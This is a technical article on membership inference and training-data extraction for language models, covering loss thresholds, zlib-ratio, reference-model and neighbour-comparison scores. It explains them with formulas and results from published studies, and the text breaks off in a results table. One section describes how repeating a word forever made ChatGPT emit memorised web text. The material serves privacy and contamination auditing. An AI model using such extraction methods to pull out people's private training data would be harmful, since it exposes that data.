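# Zlib-ratio, reference-model and neighbour attacks for detecting a language model's training text

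## Membership, loss and the problem of text difficulty

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a piece of data was in a machine-learning model's training set. For a language model, the data is a text, such as a news article, a chapter of a novel or a file of source code. A text that was in the training set is called a member, any other text is a non-member, and the model being examined is the target model. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace membership inference to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that published summary statistics could reveal whether a given person's genome was in the underlying database.

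The simplest test of whether a text was in a language model's training data measures how well the model predicts the text, because training improves a model's predictions of its training data. But some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. Three standard baselines try to correct for this by comparing the model's performance on the text with the text's compressed size (the zlib ratio), another model's performance on the same text (the reference-model score), or the model's own performance on slightly altered copies (neighbour comparison).

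Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, list privacy auditing and detecting copyright violations and test-set contamination as uses for such tests. In privacy auditing, membership can itself be sensitive. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, give the example of a training set of cancer patients' health records, where learning that someone's record was in the set reveals their diagnosis. A copyright holder wants to know whether a developer used a book. Someone who runs a benchmark wants to know whether the test questions leaked into the training data, because a model can then score well by recall.

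All of these tests need the probability the target model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that a tester can get these probabilities by running a model with open weights or through a programming interface that reports them. A chat window that returns only text is not enough, but the tester does not need the model's weights or gradients.

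### The membership game and the loss threshold

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) turns the question of membership into an experiment. A model is trained on a set drawn at random from some distribution of data. A fair coin flip then decides whether the tester receives a data point from that training set or a fresh one from the same distribution. The tester, who also has access to the model, has to say which kind of point it is. The tester's score, called the "membership advantage", is the share of members correctly called members minus the share of fresh points wrongly called members. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores very nearly 1. Because both kinds of point come from the same distribution, the point alone carries no information about the coin flip, so any advantage has to come from the model.

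For a language model the natural thing to measure is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token. For a text x of n tokens,

L(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and each probability depends on the tokens before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, and a drop of 0.02 nats from there moves the perplexity from 20.1 to 19.7.

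Training lowers the loss on the training set, so members should tend to have lower loss than comparable non-members. The loss-threshold test therefore labels x a member if L(x) is below some cut-off γ. Yeom and colleagues set the cut-off at the model's average training loss, which developers often publish, and needed one query per data point. When they tested neural networks that classify images, 50.5% to 87.4% of the points labelled members were members, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. They also proved that, for a closely related test and a loss of at most B, the advantage equals the gap between the average loss on fresh data and on training data, divided by B.

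That theorem is a problem for membership tests on large language models. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that the training and test losses of such models are nearly identical on average, although a few individual training examples stand out.

### Easy texts and hard texts

A file that repeats one sentence two hundred times has a very low loss even if the model never trained on it, because any competent language model predicts the text almost perfectly after the first few repetitions. A newly written program that opens with a standard open-source licence has a loss close to zero on the licence, which also appears in thousands of older files. A member full of serial numbers and rare surnames can keep a high loss after training. A loss threshold misclassifies all three. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models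 via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) argues that such differences between texts largely outweigh training's effect on the loss.

In one image-classification experiment, high loss was excellent evidence that a picture was not in the training data, but very low loss was no evidence that it was. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, and ran the loss threshold on both halves. It was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time.

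Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, found a similar pattern in language models by counting how often each text occurs in the training data. The study used sentences from the middle of six classic novels and OLMo 2, a family of models whose makers publish the training corpus. The non-members were mostly the same kind of sentence with one word changed. Results are reported as AUC, the chance that a random member scores as more member-like than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The loss test scored 0.66 on sentences with 1 to 9 copies in the corpus, 0.59 on those with 10 to 99 copies, and 0.57 on those with 100 to 999. The AUC fell as the number of copies rose, whereas it should have risen if low loss were mainly a trace of exposure. Only famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, reached 0.83, on a sample of just twelve. The cause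 of that higher score is unclear, since a line as well known as the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* may be easy to predict for other reasons connected with its fame.

### Subtracting an estimate of difficulty

The problem becomes easier to handle if the loss is split into parts:

L(x) = D(x) − m·τ(x) + ε.

D(x) is the text's difficulty, meaning the loss it would have under the target model if the developers had left it out of the training set. The indicator m is 1 for members and 0 for non-members. The training effect τ(x) is the amount by which training on the text lowers its loss, and ε is noise from random variation between training runs, such as the order of the data. The noise is small, at least in the one setting where it has been measured well. Banaei and colleagues compared two runs of the same training recipe, differing only in random seed, on texts that were in neither run's data.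 The difference between the two losses had a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token.

Difficulty is the large term, and nobody can observe it directly, because the tester has only the model that exists. What a tester can do is estimate it. Difficulty calibration means subtracting an estimate d(x) before applying the cut-off, so that the rule becomes: call x a member if L(x) − d(x) < γ. Written out, the calibrated score is

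[D(x) − d(x)] − m·τ(x) + ε.

If the estimate is good, the bracket is close to zero for every text, easy or hard, so differences in difficulty obscure the effect of training much less.

The most direct estimate of a text's difficulty, d(x), is the loss that a second language model, called the reference model, gives to it. The score is then L(target) − L(reference). Suppose the licence-headed program has a loss of 0.4 under both models. Its score is 0, so its low loss is no longer evidence of membership. A page of an obscure novel might have a loss of 3.1 under the target and 3.3 under the reference. Its score of −0.2 makes it the more likely member of the two, although its raw loss is far higher. The zlib ratio replaces the reference model with a compression program and divides instead of subtracting. Neighbour comparison uses the target model's average loss on altered copies of the text as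 d(x).

Subtracting a difficulty estimate can also make detection harder. Suppose the estimates vary across texts as much as the true difficulties do, and the two have a correlation of ρ. The difference between them then has a standard deviation √(2(1 − ρ)) times that of the true difficulties. At a correlation of 0.5, subtraction leaves the spread unchanged, and below 0.5 it increases the spread. Reducing the spread to a fifth requires a correlation of 0.98. The estimate must also be unaffected by training on the text. If the reference model was also trained on x, its loss on x is lower too, and subtracting that loss removes part of the signal the tester is looking for.

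### What calibration can gain

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Assume that the scores of members and of non-members both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and that the members' average is lower by a fixed training effect τ. Take a random non-member and a random member and subtract the member's score from the non-member's. The result is normal with mean τ and standard deviation σ√2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

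AUC = Φ(τ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table applies the formula to a small and a large training effect, each with a wide and a narrow spread. The last column gives the true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, which is the share of members a test catches when its cut-off is strict enough to flag only 1% of non-members.

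| Training effect τ (nats per token) | Spread σ (nats per token) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.511 | 1.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.556 | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 37% |

The AUC depends only on the ratio of the training effect to the spread. With the larger effect, calibration that cuts the spread to a fifth turns a weak test into a good one. With the smaller effect, the same reduction still leaves the test nearly useless. If training has no effect, the AUC is 0.5 however much calibration reduces the spread.

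Watson and colleagues' results on image classifiers are consistent with this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their model was 99.0% accurate on training images and 98.9% on test images, a sign that training left almost no trace of individual members. Calibrating the loss with a reference model raised the AUC only from 0.505 to 0.519. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 94.6% on training images and 74.0% on test images, calibration raised the AUC from 0.676 to 0.731. On CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred classes, accuracy was 93.8% on training images and 37.3% on test images. The raw loss already separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.911, and calibration lowered it slightly to 0.903.

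The smaller effect in the table is the realistic one for a text that occurs once in a language model's training data. Banaei and colleagues re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of several thousand matched pairs. The official run, which lacked these insertions but was otherwise identical, served as the reference. Across 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and went in once, the training effect was 0.0221 nats per token, and plain loss had an AUC of 0.519. From those two numbers, the formula gives a spread of roughly a third of a nat, about fifteen times the effect.

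Subtracting the loss under the official run raised the AUC to 0.767. The formula gives a close value, Φ(0.0221 / 0.0309) = 0.76, where 0.0309 is the standard deviation of the difference in score between the two documents of a pair. It replaces σ√2 because it already compares two documents. The agreement is partly luck. Under the same assumptions, 76% of the pairs should have come out in the right order, but 85.4% did, and the TPR at 1% FPR should have been about 9%, but it was 3.8%. Real scores are not normally distributed, and non-members with extreme scores account for most of the shortfall at a strict cut-off. A real tester would also do worse than 0.767, since nobody outside such an experiment has a reference model that differs from the target only in the texts under test.

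### Why a high AUC is not enough

Most recent work reports both the AUC and the TPR at a low FPR because an attack can score 0.767 on the first and only 3.8% on the second. The AUC averages over every cut-off, including ones too lax for any accuser to use. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first endangers anyone's privacy. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low, fixed FPR. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the loss threshold identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%.

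Even when a test has a respectable TPR, most of the texts it flags can be non-members if members are rare. Suppose 200 of 100,000 texts are members, about the proportion of training slots that Banaei and colleagues replaced. A test with their 3.8% TPR at 1% FPR would flag about 8 members and 998 non-members, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. If half the texts were members, 79% of the flags would be right.

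### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The size of the training effect depends heavily on how many times the model trains on a text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses a huge general corpus, and developers usually make only about one pass (an epoch) over it. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, often for many epochs. Duan and colleagues observe that the earlier studies with strong results mostly attacked models trained for more than ten epochs.

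Repetition has a strong effect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers repeatedly, the training effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.328 for sixteen. The larger effect in the table corresponds to about ten copies. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained one small model for one epoch on a dataset and another of the same design for two epochs on half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC of their attack, which used many reference models, was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second.

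Fine-tuning also helps the tester because the pretrained model the developers started from is often public and makes a natural reference model, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) assumes. It has the same training history as the target except for the fine-tuning data. A fine-tuned model therefore tends to show a larger effect and allow a better estimate of difficulty, so a score that does well on fine-tuning data may still fail on pretraining data.

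### Members and non-members from one distribution

All of these figures rest on the assumption that members and non-members are equally difficult on average. The coin toss in the membership game ensures this, but collecting the two groups separately does not. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. If every training text, and no other text, began with the same phrase about a quick brown fox, a test could identify members almost perfectly by looking for the phrase, without using the model. Such a difference between the groups, which exists without any training effect, is called a distribution shift.

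Subtler shifts have the same effect to a lesser degree. If the members in the first row of the table were also easier by 0.3 nats per token, perhaps because they came from a plainer source, the AUC of the loss threshold would rise from 0.511 to 0.67. It would be 0.66 even if training had no effect. A well-calibrated score would subtract the 0.3 nats along with the rest of the difficulty and have an AUC of 0.556, as in the second row. The loss threshold would therefore do better on this benchmark, even though the calibrated score is the better test of membership.

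Nik Khah measured how much the choice of non-members matters, using twelve famous lines as the members. With the same model and members, the loss test had an AUC of 0.83 when the non-members were near-copies with a word changed and 0.94 when they were newly written prose.

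## The zlib ratio in the 2021 study of GPT-2

The zlib ratio was first used to sort a model's own output. To study training-data extraction, Carlini and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of samples with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and looked for passages copied word for word from its training data. They could not check every sample by hand, so they needed a membership test to pick out the likely copies.

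OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from public web pages linked on Reddit, so extracting that text would do little harm. OpenAI had never released the dataset, so the researchers could not fit their methods to it, even by accident. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had gone through the data about twelve times, but its average loss on training text was only about 10% below its loss on other text.

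The researchers first used plain perplexity. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each and looked at those with the lowest perplexity. Some were training text, such as the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site, but everything they recognised had probably occurred many times in the training data. Most of the samples that were not training text repeated one phrase over and over.

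### Six scores and eighteen rankings

To get more varied text, the researchers generated three sets of 200,000 samples. For the "top-n" set, GPT-2 started from an empty prompt and drew each token from the 40 most probable. For the "temperature" set, they flattened the model's probabilities at the start and gradually restored them over the first 20 tokens, which produced more unusual openings. For the "Internet" set, they gave GPT-2 between 5 and 10 tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and let it continue.

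They then ranked each set by plain perplexity and by five other scores, giving eighteen rankings in all. From the top 1,000 samples in each ranking, they chose 100 to inspect. They skipped near-duplicates and favoured higher-ranked samples, so that half of the 100 came from the top 250. One of four authors searched the web for each sample and counted it as memorised if a substantial part of it matched a page exactly. The GPT-2 team at OpenAI then checked the samples against the real training data. The table gives the number of confirmed copies in each group of 100.

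| Score | How it ranks a sample | Top-n | Temperature | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Perplexity under the largest GPT-2 | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Small | Loss under the largest GPT-2 divided by loss under the smallest | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Medium | The same, with a medium-sized GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| zlib | Loss divided by compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Window | Lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens | 33 | 28 | 58 |
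| Lowercase | Perplexity divided by perplexity after changing all capitals to small letters | 53 | 22 | 60 |

Of the 1,800 samples, 604 different ones were training text, about a third. Some ranked highly under more than one score, so the numbers in the table add up to 734, or 41% of all the picks. The zlib ratio produced 172 hits in 300, compared with 141 for the comparison with the smallest GPT-2 and 51 for perplexity. Its lead over perplexity is far too large to be due to chance. On the Internet set, the zlib ratio beat lowercasing by 67 to 60, but chance can easily move a count out of 100 by five, so this lead is weak evidence that it works better.

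The scores also found different kinds of text. Of the 172 zlib hits, 40 were news and 31 were licences, terms of use or copyright notices, and much of this text appears in many places. Only one hit contained a high-entropy string, a random-looking sequence such as an identification code. The comparison with the smallest GPT-2 found 13 of these, and the comparison with the medium-sized one found 10. The rare strings matter more for privacy because software licences are public.

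The smaller GPT-2 models probably did better on rare text because OpenAI had trained them on the same pages. They too predict a common licence well, so dividing by their loss makes the licence look unremarkable. But small models memorise less, so a rare string that only the large model has memorised stands out. In a separate test, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen web addresses that occurred between 8 and 359 times in the training data, all within a single document. The largest model reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without extra hints. zlib has no training data, so it compresses a famous licence about as well as an unpublished contract in the same style.

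### How compressed size measures surprise

zlib is a widely used compression library. Its output follows the DEFLATE format, which Deutsch set out in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (1996). Compression takes two steps.

The compressor first replaces repeated strings with pointers. It works through the text from the start, and when the next three or more bytes match something in the previous 32,768 bytes, it can write a pointer in their place. (In plain English text, one byte is one character.) A pointer consists of a length and a distance, for example "go back 12 bytes and copy 258". The length can exceed the distance because the copy can include bytes it has just produced. After the letters XY, a pointer with distance 2 and length 5 produces XYXYX. One pointer can copy at most 258 bytes, so a 1,000-byte text that repeats "I love you. " shrinks to 12 ordinary characters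 and four pointers, which take up a little under 30 bytes.

The compressor then applies Huffman coding, which gives common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. Suppose half the letters in a text are B, a quarter are A, an eighth are C and an eighth are D. With codes of 1 bit for B, 2 bits for A and 3 bits each for C and D, the text needs an average of 1.75 bits per letter, whereas codes of equal length would need 2. In English, the space and the letter "e" get short codes and "z" gets a long one. DEFLATE codes the lengths and distances of the pointers in the same way.

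The code lengths in this example are exactly −log₂ of each letter's frequency. A language model's loss is also an average of −log p, but it uses natural logarithms and the model's predictions are much better. The compressed size of a text is therefore roughly its total loss under a very crude model that predicts characters from how common they are and from repetitions earlier in the text. So the zlib ratio also compares the language model with a reference model, but one that learns afresh from each text.

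Zlib is a weak model of text. According to Deutsch, English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3. A short passage tends to shrink less, because it has fewer repetitions and the output usually has to include the table of codes. A 1,000-byte news item might compress to 600 bytes, or 4,800 bits. If the item has 220 tokens and a language model's average loss is 3.0 nats per token, the total loss is 660 nats, or about 950 bits.

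This difference in scale is a reason to divide rather than subtract. Subtracting 4,800 bits from 950 would give a score that mostly reflected how poorly zlib compresses text. Division works without converting units, provided that compressed size rises roughly in proportion to the text's difficulty. If the proportion were exact, every non-member of a given length would have the same ratio, and a member would have a slightly lower one.

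### A worked example

The next table compares three texts of 1,000 bytes each. The losses and sizes are invented for illustration.

| Text | Loss (nats per token) | Compressed size (bytes) | Loss ÷ size | Perplexity ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | 0.1 | 30 | 0.0033 | 0.037 |
| Ordinary news item | 3.0 | 600 | 0.0050 | 0.033 |
| Memorised passage | 0.1 | 600 | 0.00017 | 0.0018 |

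A loss threshold cannot separate the repeated phrase from the memorised passage, since both have a loss of 0.1. The memorised passage's zlib ratio is one-twentieth of the phrase's and one-thirtieth of the news item's. A cut-off at 0.001 would flag only the memorised passage.

Carlini and colleagues plotted perplexity against compressed size for 200,000 GPT-2 samples. Most points lay along a diagonal, because text that GPT-2 predicts more easily also tends to compress better. The samples most likely to be copies of training text lay far from the diagonal, with low perplexity and a large compressed size.

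### Loss or perplexity in the numerator

The table needs its last column because researchers do not all compute the same ratio. Carlini and colleagues divide perplexity by compressed size when they explain the idea, but in the list of scores behind their results they divide the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. An independent reimplementation of their attack, listed in the software index Ecosyste.ms, also uses the logarithm, as do Arkhmammadova and colleagues (2025), in *Win-k*, and *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026). *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) describes the score as perplexity over compressed size.

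Measuring the compressed size in bits instead of bytes divides every score by eight and doesn't change the ranking, but replacing loss with perplexity can change it. In the table, the repeated phrase looks more like a member than the news item does when the numerator is loss, and slightly less like one when the numerator is perplexity.

The choice between perplexity and loss matters most for texts with very low loss. Perplexity can never fall below 1, so the perplexity version is close to 1 divided by the compressed size for these texts, and it hardly changes between a loss of 0.1 and a loss of 0.01. The loss version changes by a factor of ten, but it can still favour repetitive text. If the loss on the repeated phrase fell below 0.005, its ratio under the loss version would drop below that of the memorised passage, and the phrase would again look like the better candidate. Under the perplexity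 version, the phrase's ratio would still be about eighteen times that of the memorised passage.

### Where compressed size misjudges difficulty

Compression picks up repetition and the frequency of characters, but not meaning or general knowledge. In an extreme case, GPT-2 continued π correctly for 824 digits when given a suitable prompt. zlib needs at least 3.3 bits for each of those digits, as it would for random ones, because the ten digits occur about equally often and in no repeating pattern. Shuffling the words of a news item, by contrast, changes its compressed size only a little but makes it much harder for a language model to predict.

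A new program that opens with a standard licence can produce a false positive with both the loss threshold and the zlib ratio. The model's loss on the licence is close to zero, but the licence compresses about as well as other English text. If the licence makes up most of the text being tested, the zlib ratio will be very low, and a tester will wrongly conclude that the program was in the training data. In the GPT-2 study, a low ratio for a licence counted as a success, because a licence that GPT-2 generates is training text.

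zlib also has little to work with in short texts. Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, used passages of 100 tokens that occurred once in the training data of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated several continuations and kept the one with the best score. Ranking by perplexity recovered the true continuation for 37.0% of the passages, and dividing perplexity by compressed size recovered it for 37.1%. Multiplying perplexity by compressed size also gave 37.1%. If dividing and multiplying by a number work equally well, the number carries almost no useful information about which continuation is right.

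This is partly because all the candidates for a passage continue the same text and have the same number of tokens, so they differ little in difficulty. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reports a similar ranking test and a second test in which difficulty does vary. In the ranking test, with 20 continuations for each of 1,000 passages, plain likelihood recovered 50.8% and the zlib ratio 50.1%. The second test pooled the best continuation for each passage and measured how well each method identified the genuine copies. These candidates came from 1,000 different documents, so a good correction for difficulty should have helped, but plain likelihood had an AUC of 0.826 and the zlib ratio 0.822. On a larger set of 15,000 passages the AUCs were 0.833 and 0.829, though at an FPR of 5% the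 zlib ratio was slightly ahead, with a TPR of 40.4% compared with 39.4%.

The zlib correction has almost no effect on even shorter texts. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails that contained phone numbers, had the models complete the numbers, and tested how well each method identified the correct completions. Plain likelihood had an AUC of 0.906 for one model and 0.913 for the other, compared with 0.905 and 0.912 for the zlib ratio. Phone numbers all have about the same compressed size, so dividing by it does little more than rescale the scores.

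### The bias towards long texts

The usual form of the ratio divides the average loss per token, which does not grow with the length of a text, by the total compressed size, which does. For example, two news items outside the training set might both have a loss of 3.0, but one compresses to 450 bytes and the other, which is longer, to 850. Their ratios are 0.0067 and 0.0035. A lower ratio is taken as a sign of membership, so the longer item looks more like a member. If the members in a benchmark were longer on average than the non-members, the zlib ratio would separate the two groups even if training had no effect.

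A tester can avoid this by cutting all texts to the same length before scoring them, or by dividing the total loss, not the average, by the compressed size. If the two items have 180 and 340 tokens, their total losses are 540 and 1,020 nats, and both ratios come to 1.2.

All the samples in the GPT-2 study had 256 tokens, which removed most of the bias, but some may have remained because tokens differ in length. English tokens average between four and five characters, so 256 of them make up more than 1,100 bytes, which might compress to about 650. Random hexadecimal digits, such as those in identification codes, split into tokens of perhaps two characters. At 4 bits per digit, 256 such tokens compress to roughly 256 bytes. If the loss per token were the same, the codes' ratio would be two and a half times that of the English text, and they would rank well below it. This may be another reason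 why the zlib ranking turned up only one high-entropy string.

### Later use on ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) returned to the method with larger models and automatic checking. Instead of having people look up samples one at a time, they collected nine terabytes of web text and searched it for exact copies of at least 50 tokens of the models' output. By their estimate, the earlier study had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. In a billion tokens generated with GPT-2, they found more than 165,000 different 50-token strings that also occurred in their web text.

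By their figures, about 0.135% of the tokens GPT-2 generated belonged to a copied string. At that rate, at most 0.7% of 256-token samples would contain a copy, so even the perplexity ranking, which found 9 copies per 100 samples on the top-n set, did much better than random selection. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts and different definitions of a copy.

The main target was ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). OpenAI had trained it to behave as a chat assistant, and under ordinary prompts it almost never reproduced training text. Nasr and colleagues found that if they asked it to repeat a single word such as "poem" forever, it would repeat the word several hundred times and then switch to unrelated text, some of it copied from web pages. They extracted more than 10,000 different passages with $200 worth of queries.

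An attacker without nine terabytes of web text would need another way to recognise the copies, so the researchers used the ratio of perplexity to compressed size. They labelled 494 outputs by hand and found 150 of them on the web, more than twice the 70 that their automatic search had identified. They describe the ratio as highly accurate at separating copies from invented text, but the precision they give at the lowest threshold is only "above 30%". Because 150 of 494 is already 30%, choosing outputs at random would have done about as well, and the figure does not show how much the ratio contributed. They also note that gpt-3.5-turbo did not publish its token probabilities, which an outsider would need to compute the ratio.

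### Ranking outputs and judging documents

All of these studies applied the zlib ratio to text that the target model had generated. Ranking such text well is weak evidence that the ratio can identify whether a given document was in the training set.

Someone who extracts training data can ignore nearly all of the candidates. Carlini and colleagues picked candidates from the top 0.5% of each ranking and did not need to find copies further down. They could therefore report how many of their picks were right, but not how many copies they had missed or what share of the non-copies would pass a given cut-off. An author who asks whether a model was trained on a particular book needs an answer for that book, wherever it ranks.

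The non-members also differ. Many of the misleading samples among a model's own outputs repeat one phrase over and over, and the ratio handles these well because they compress to almost nothing. Few published documents are this repetitive. How hard a news article or novel is to predict depends mostly on its subject, its style and how much of it is common knowledge, and compressed size is a poor guide to all of these.

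The largest difference is in the members. A passage that a model reproduces word for word usually has a loss near zero, like the memorised passage in the worked example, whose ratio was one-thirtieth of the news item's. A document that went into training once usually has almost the same loss as it would have had if it had been left out. Banaei and colleagues measured a training effect of 0.0221 nats per token, which would lower the zlib ratio of a news item with a loss of 3.0 by only 0.7%. Adding four or five bytes to a compressed size of 600 lowers the ratio by about the same amount, and rewording one sentence could easily have a larger effect.

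## Neighbour comparison on fine-tuned GPT-2

Neighbour comparison holds a document's subject, style and facts almost constant, whereas compressed size reflects little of them. The tester makes many copies of the text, each with a small change such as one replaced word, and compares the target model's average loss on the copies with its loss on the original. If the loss on the original is much lower, one possible explanation is that the model was trained on that text.

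Mattern and colleagues designed neighbour comparison for testers who have no data resembling the target model's training set. Hospitals do not publish patient records, for example, so an outsider cannot train a good reference model for a hospital's chatbot. The method needs only the target's token probabilities and a public model that can suggest substitute words.

### Making the neighbours

The public model is BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, whereas GPT-2 uses only the words before it. The simplest method, hiding a word and letting BERT fill the gap, can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For example, if the last word of "The movie was great" is hidden, BERT may well suggest "bad". If BERT receives the original word in full, it mostly predicts that same word.

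Mattern and colleagues adopt a compromise that Zhou and colleagues used in 2019 to find synonyms with BERT. BERT receives each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method randomly sets about 70% of the original word's numbers to zero, which is called dropout. The remaining numbers steer BERT towards words with a similar meaning.

Each candidate then gets a score. If ŵ is the original word at some position and w̃ is a possible substitute, the score is

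p_swap(ŵ, w̃) = p(w̃) / (1 − p(ŵ)),

where both probabilities come from BERT. The division makes the scores of all the substitutes at one position add up to 1, so that positions become comparable. Suppose BERT gives "great" a probability of 60% and "good" 20%. The score of "good" is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. At another position, BERT gives "movie" 90% and "film" 8%, so "film" scores 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8. Replacing "movie" with "film" therefore ranks higher, although "film" has the lower raw probability.

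The method ranks the swaps at all positions together, keeps the best 100 and makes one neighbour from each. Every neighbour differs from the original by a single word.

### From losses to a score

The neighbour score is the text's loss minus the average loss of its n neighbours:

score(x) = L(x) − (1/n) · Σ L(x̃ᵢ).

A strongly negative score suggests membership. The following table gives two invented examples.

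| Text | Loss | Average loss of neighbours | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member: a report on a minor court case | 2.80 | 2.95 | −0.15 |
| Non-member: a simple weather report | 2.10 | 2.13 | −0.03 |

Loss ranks these two reports in the wrong order because the weather report is easier to predict, so any loss cut-off that flags the court report also flags the weather report. A cut-off of −0.10 on the neighbour score flags only the court report.

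GPT-2 predicts from left to right, so the tokens before the changed word have the same probabilities in both versions, and the whole gap comes from the changed word and the tokens after it. If the court report has 40 tokens, a gap of 0.15 nats per token is 6 nats in total, perhaps 4 from the changed word and 2 from the tokens after it.

This also makes the score depend on length. If changing a word raises the total loss by 2 nats in any text, the gap is 0.10 nats per token in a 20-token tweet and 0.01 in a 200-token article. Short texts therefore look more like members, the opposite of the zlib ratio's bias. Comparing total losses instead of averages would remove most of the effect.

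### The curvature interpretation

The score also has a geometric interpretation. Treat the embeddings of a text as a point x in a space with many dimensions, and the loss as a surface above that space. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient, or slope, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the surface curves. Now average over many changes with mean zero and covariance Σ. The slope term disappears, because steps uphill and downhill balance, and what remains is

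average neighbour loss − L(x) ≈ ½ tr(HΣ).

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the right-hand side is half the second derivative times the variance of the changes. If the loss near a text is 2.80 + 3δ² and the changes δ are +0.1 and −0.1, the second derivative is 6, the variance is 0.01 and the gap is 0.03. If the loss were linear, the gap would be zero, however steep the slope. A large gap means the text lies at the bottom of a dip in the loss, as we would expect if training had lowered the loss on that text more than on the texts around it.

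Word swaps fit this picture only loosely. The approximation holds only for small steps, but every swap is a jump because there is no text halfway between "film" and "movie". The swaps also need not average to zero. If BERT tends to suggest more common words than the author used, the changes favour one direction and part of the slope remains in the gap.

Two later methods follow the mathematics more closely. In *Noisy Neighbors*, Galli, Melis and Cucinotta (2024) add zero-mean Gaussian noise to the embeddings, and the tester can make the noise as small as they like. SPV-MIA, an attack described in Wu and Cao's survey, pairs each change with its opposite, so that the slope cancels even if the changes tend in one direction. However, a word swap has no exact opposite, so the pairing can only be approximate for text.

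*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to detecting machine-written text a few months before Mattern and colleagues' paper, which credits it as similar. It rewrites small parts of a passage with T5, another public model, and compares the log-probabilities of the original and the rewrites under the model that may have written the passage. Text that a model wrote tends to lie near a local peak of that model's log-probability, which is a dip in its loss. On machine-written news articles, this method beat the best earlier one of its kind by more than 0.1 in AUC for several models. So a text can lie in a dip because the target model wrote it, even if it was never in the training set.

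### Results on news, tweets and Wikipedia

Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) separately on 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets and 100,000 excerpts from Wikipedia. They used an equal number of texts from each collection as non-members. Fine-tuning cut the model's perplexity on held-out news from 56.8 to 30.0 and on held-out tweets from 200.3 to 84.7.

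The experiments compared the neighbour score with plain loss and with several reference models, all built on the same GPT-2. One reference was GPT-2 before fine-tuning. For news and tweets, two others were trained on data that an outsider might plausibly find. The news references used either other categories of the same collection or a different news dataset, and the tweet references used posts from either a mental-health dataset or an offensive-language dataset. The ideal reference was trained on another part of the target's own collection, which a real outsider would rarely have.

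| Test | News: TPR at 1% FPR | Tweets: TPR at 1% FPR | Wikipedia: TPR at 1% FPR | News: AUC | Tweets: AUC | Wikipedia: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.50% | 2.08% | 1.06% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
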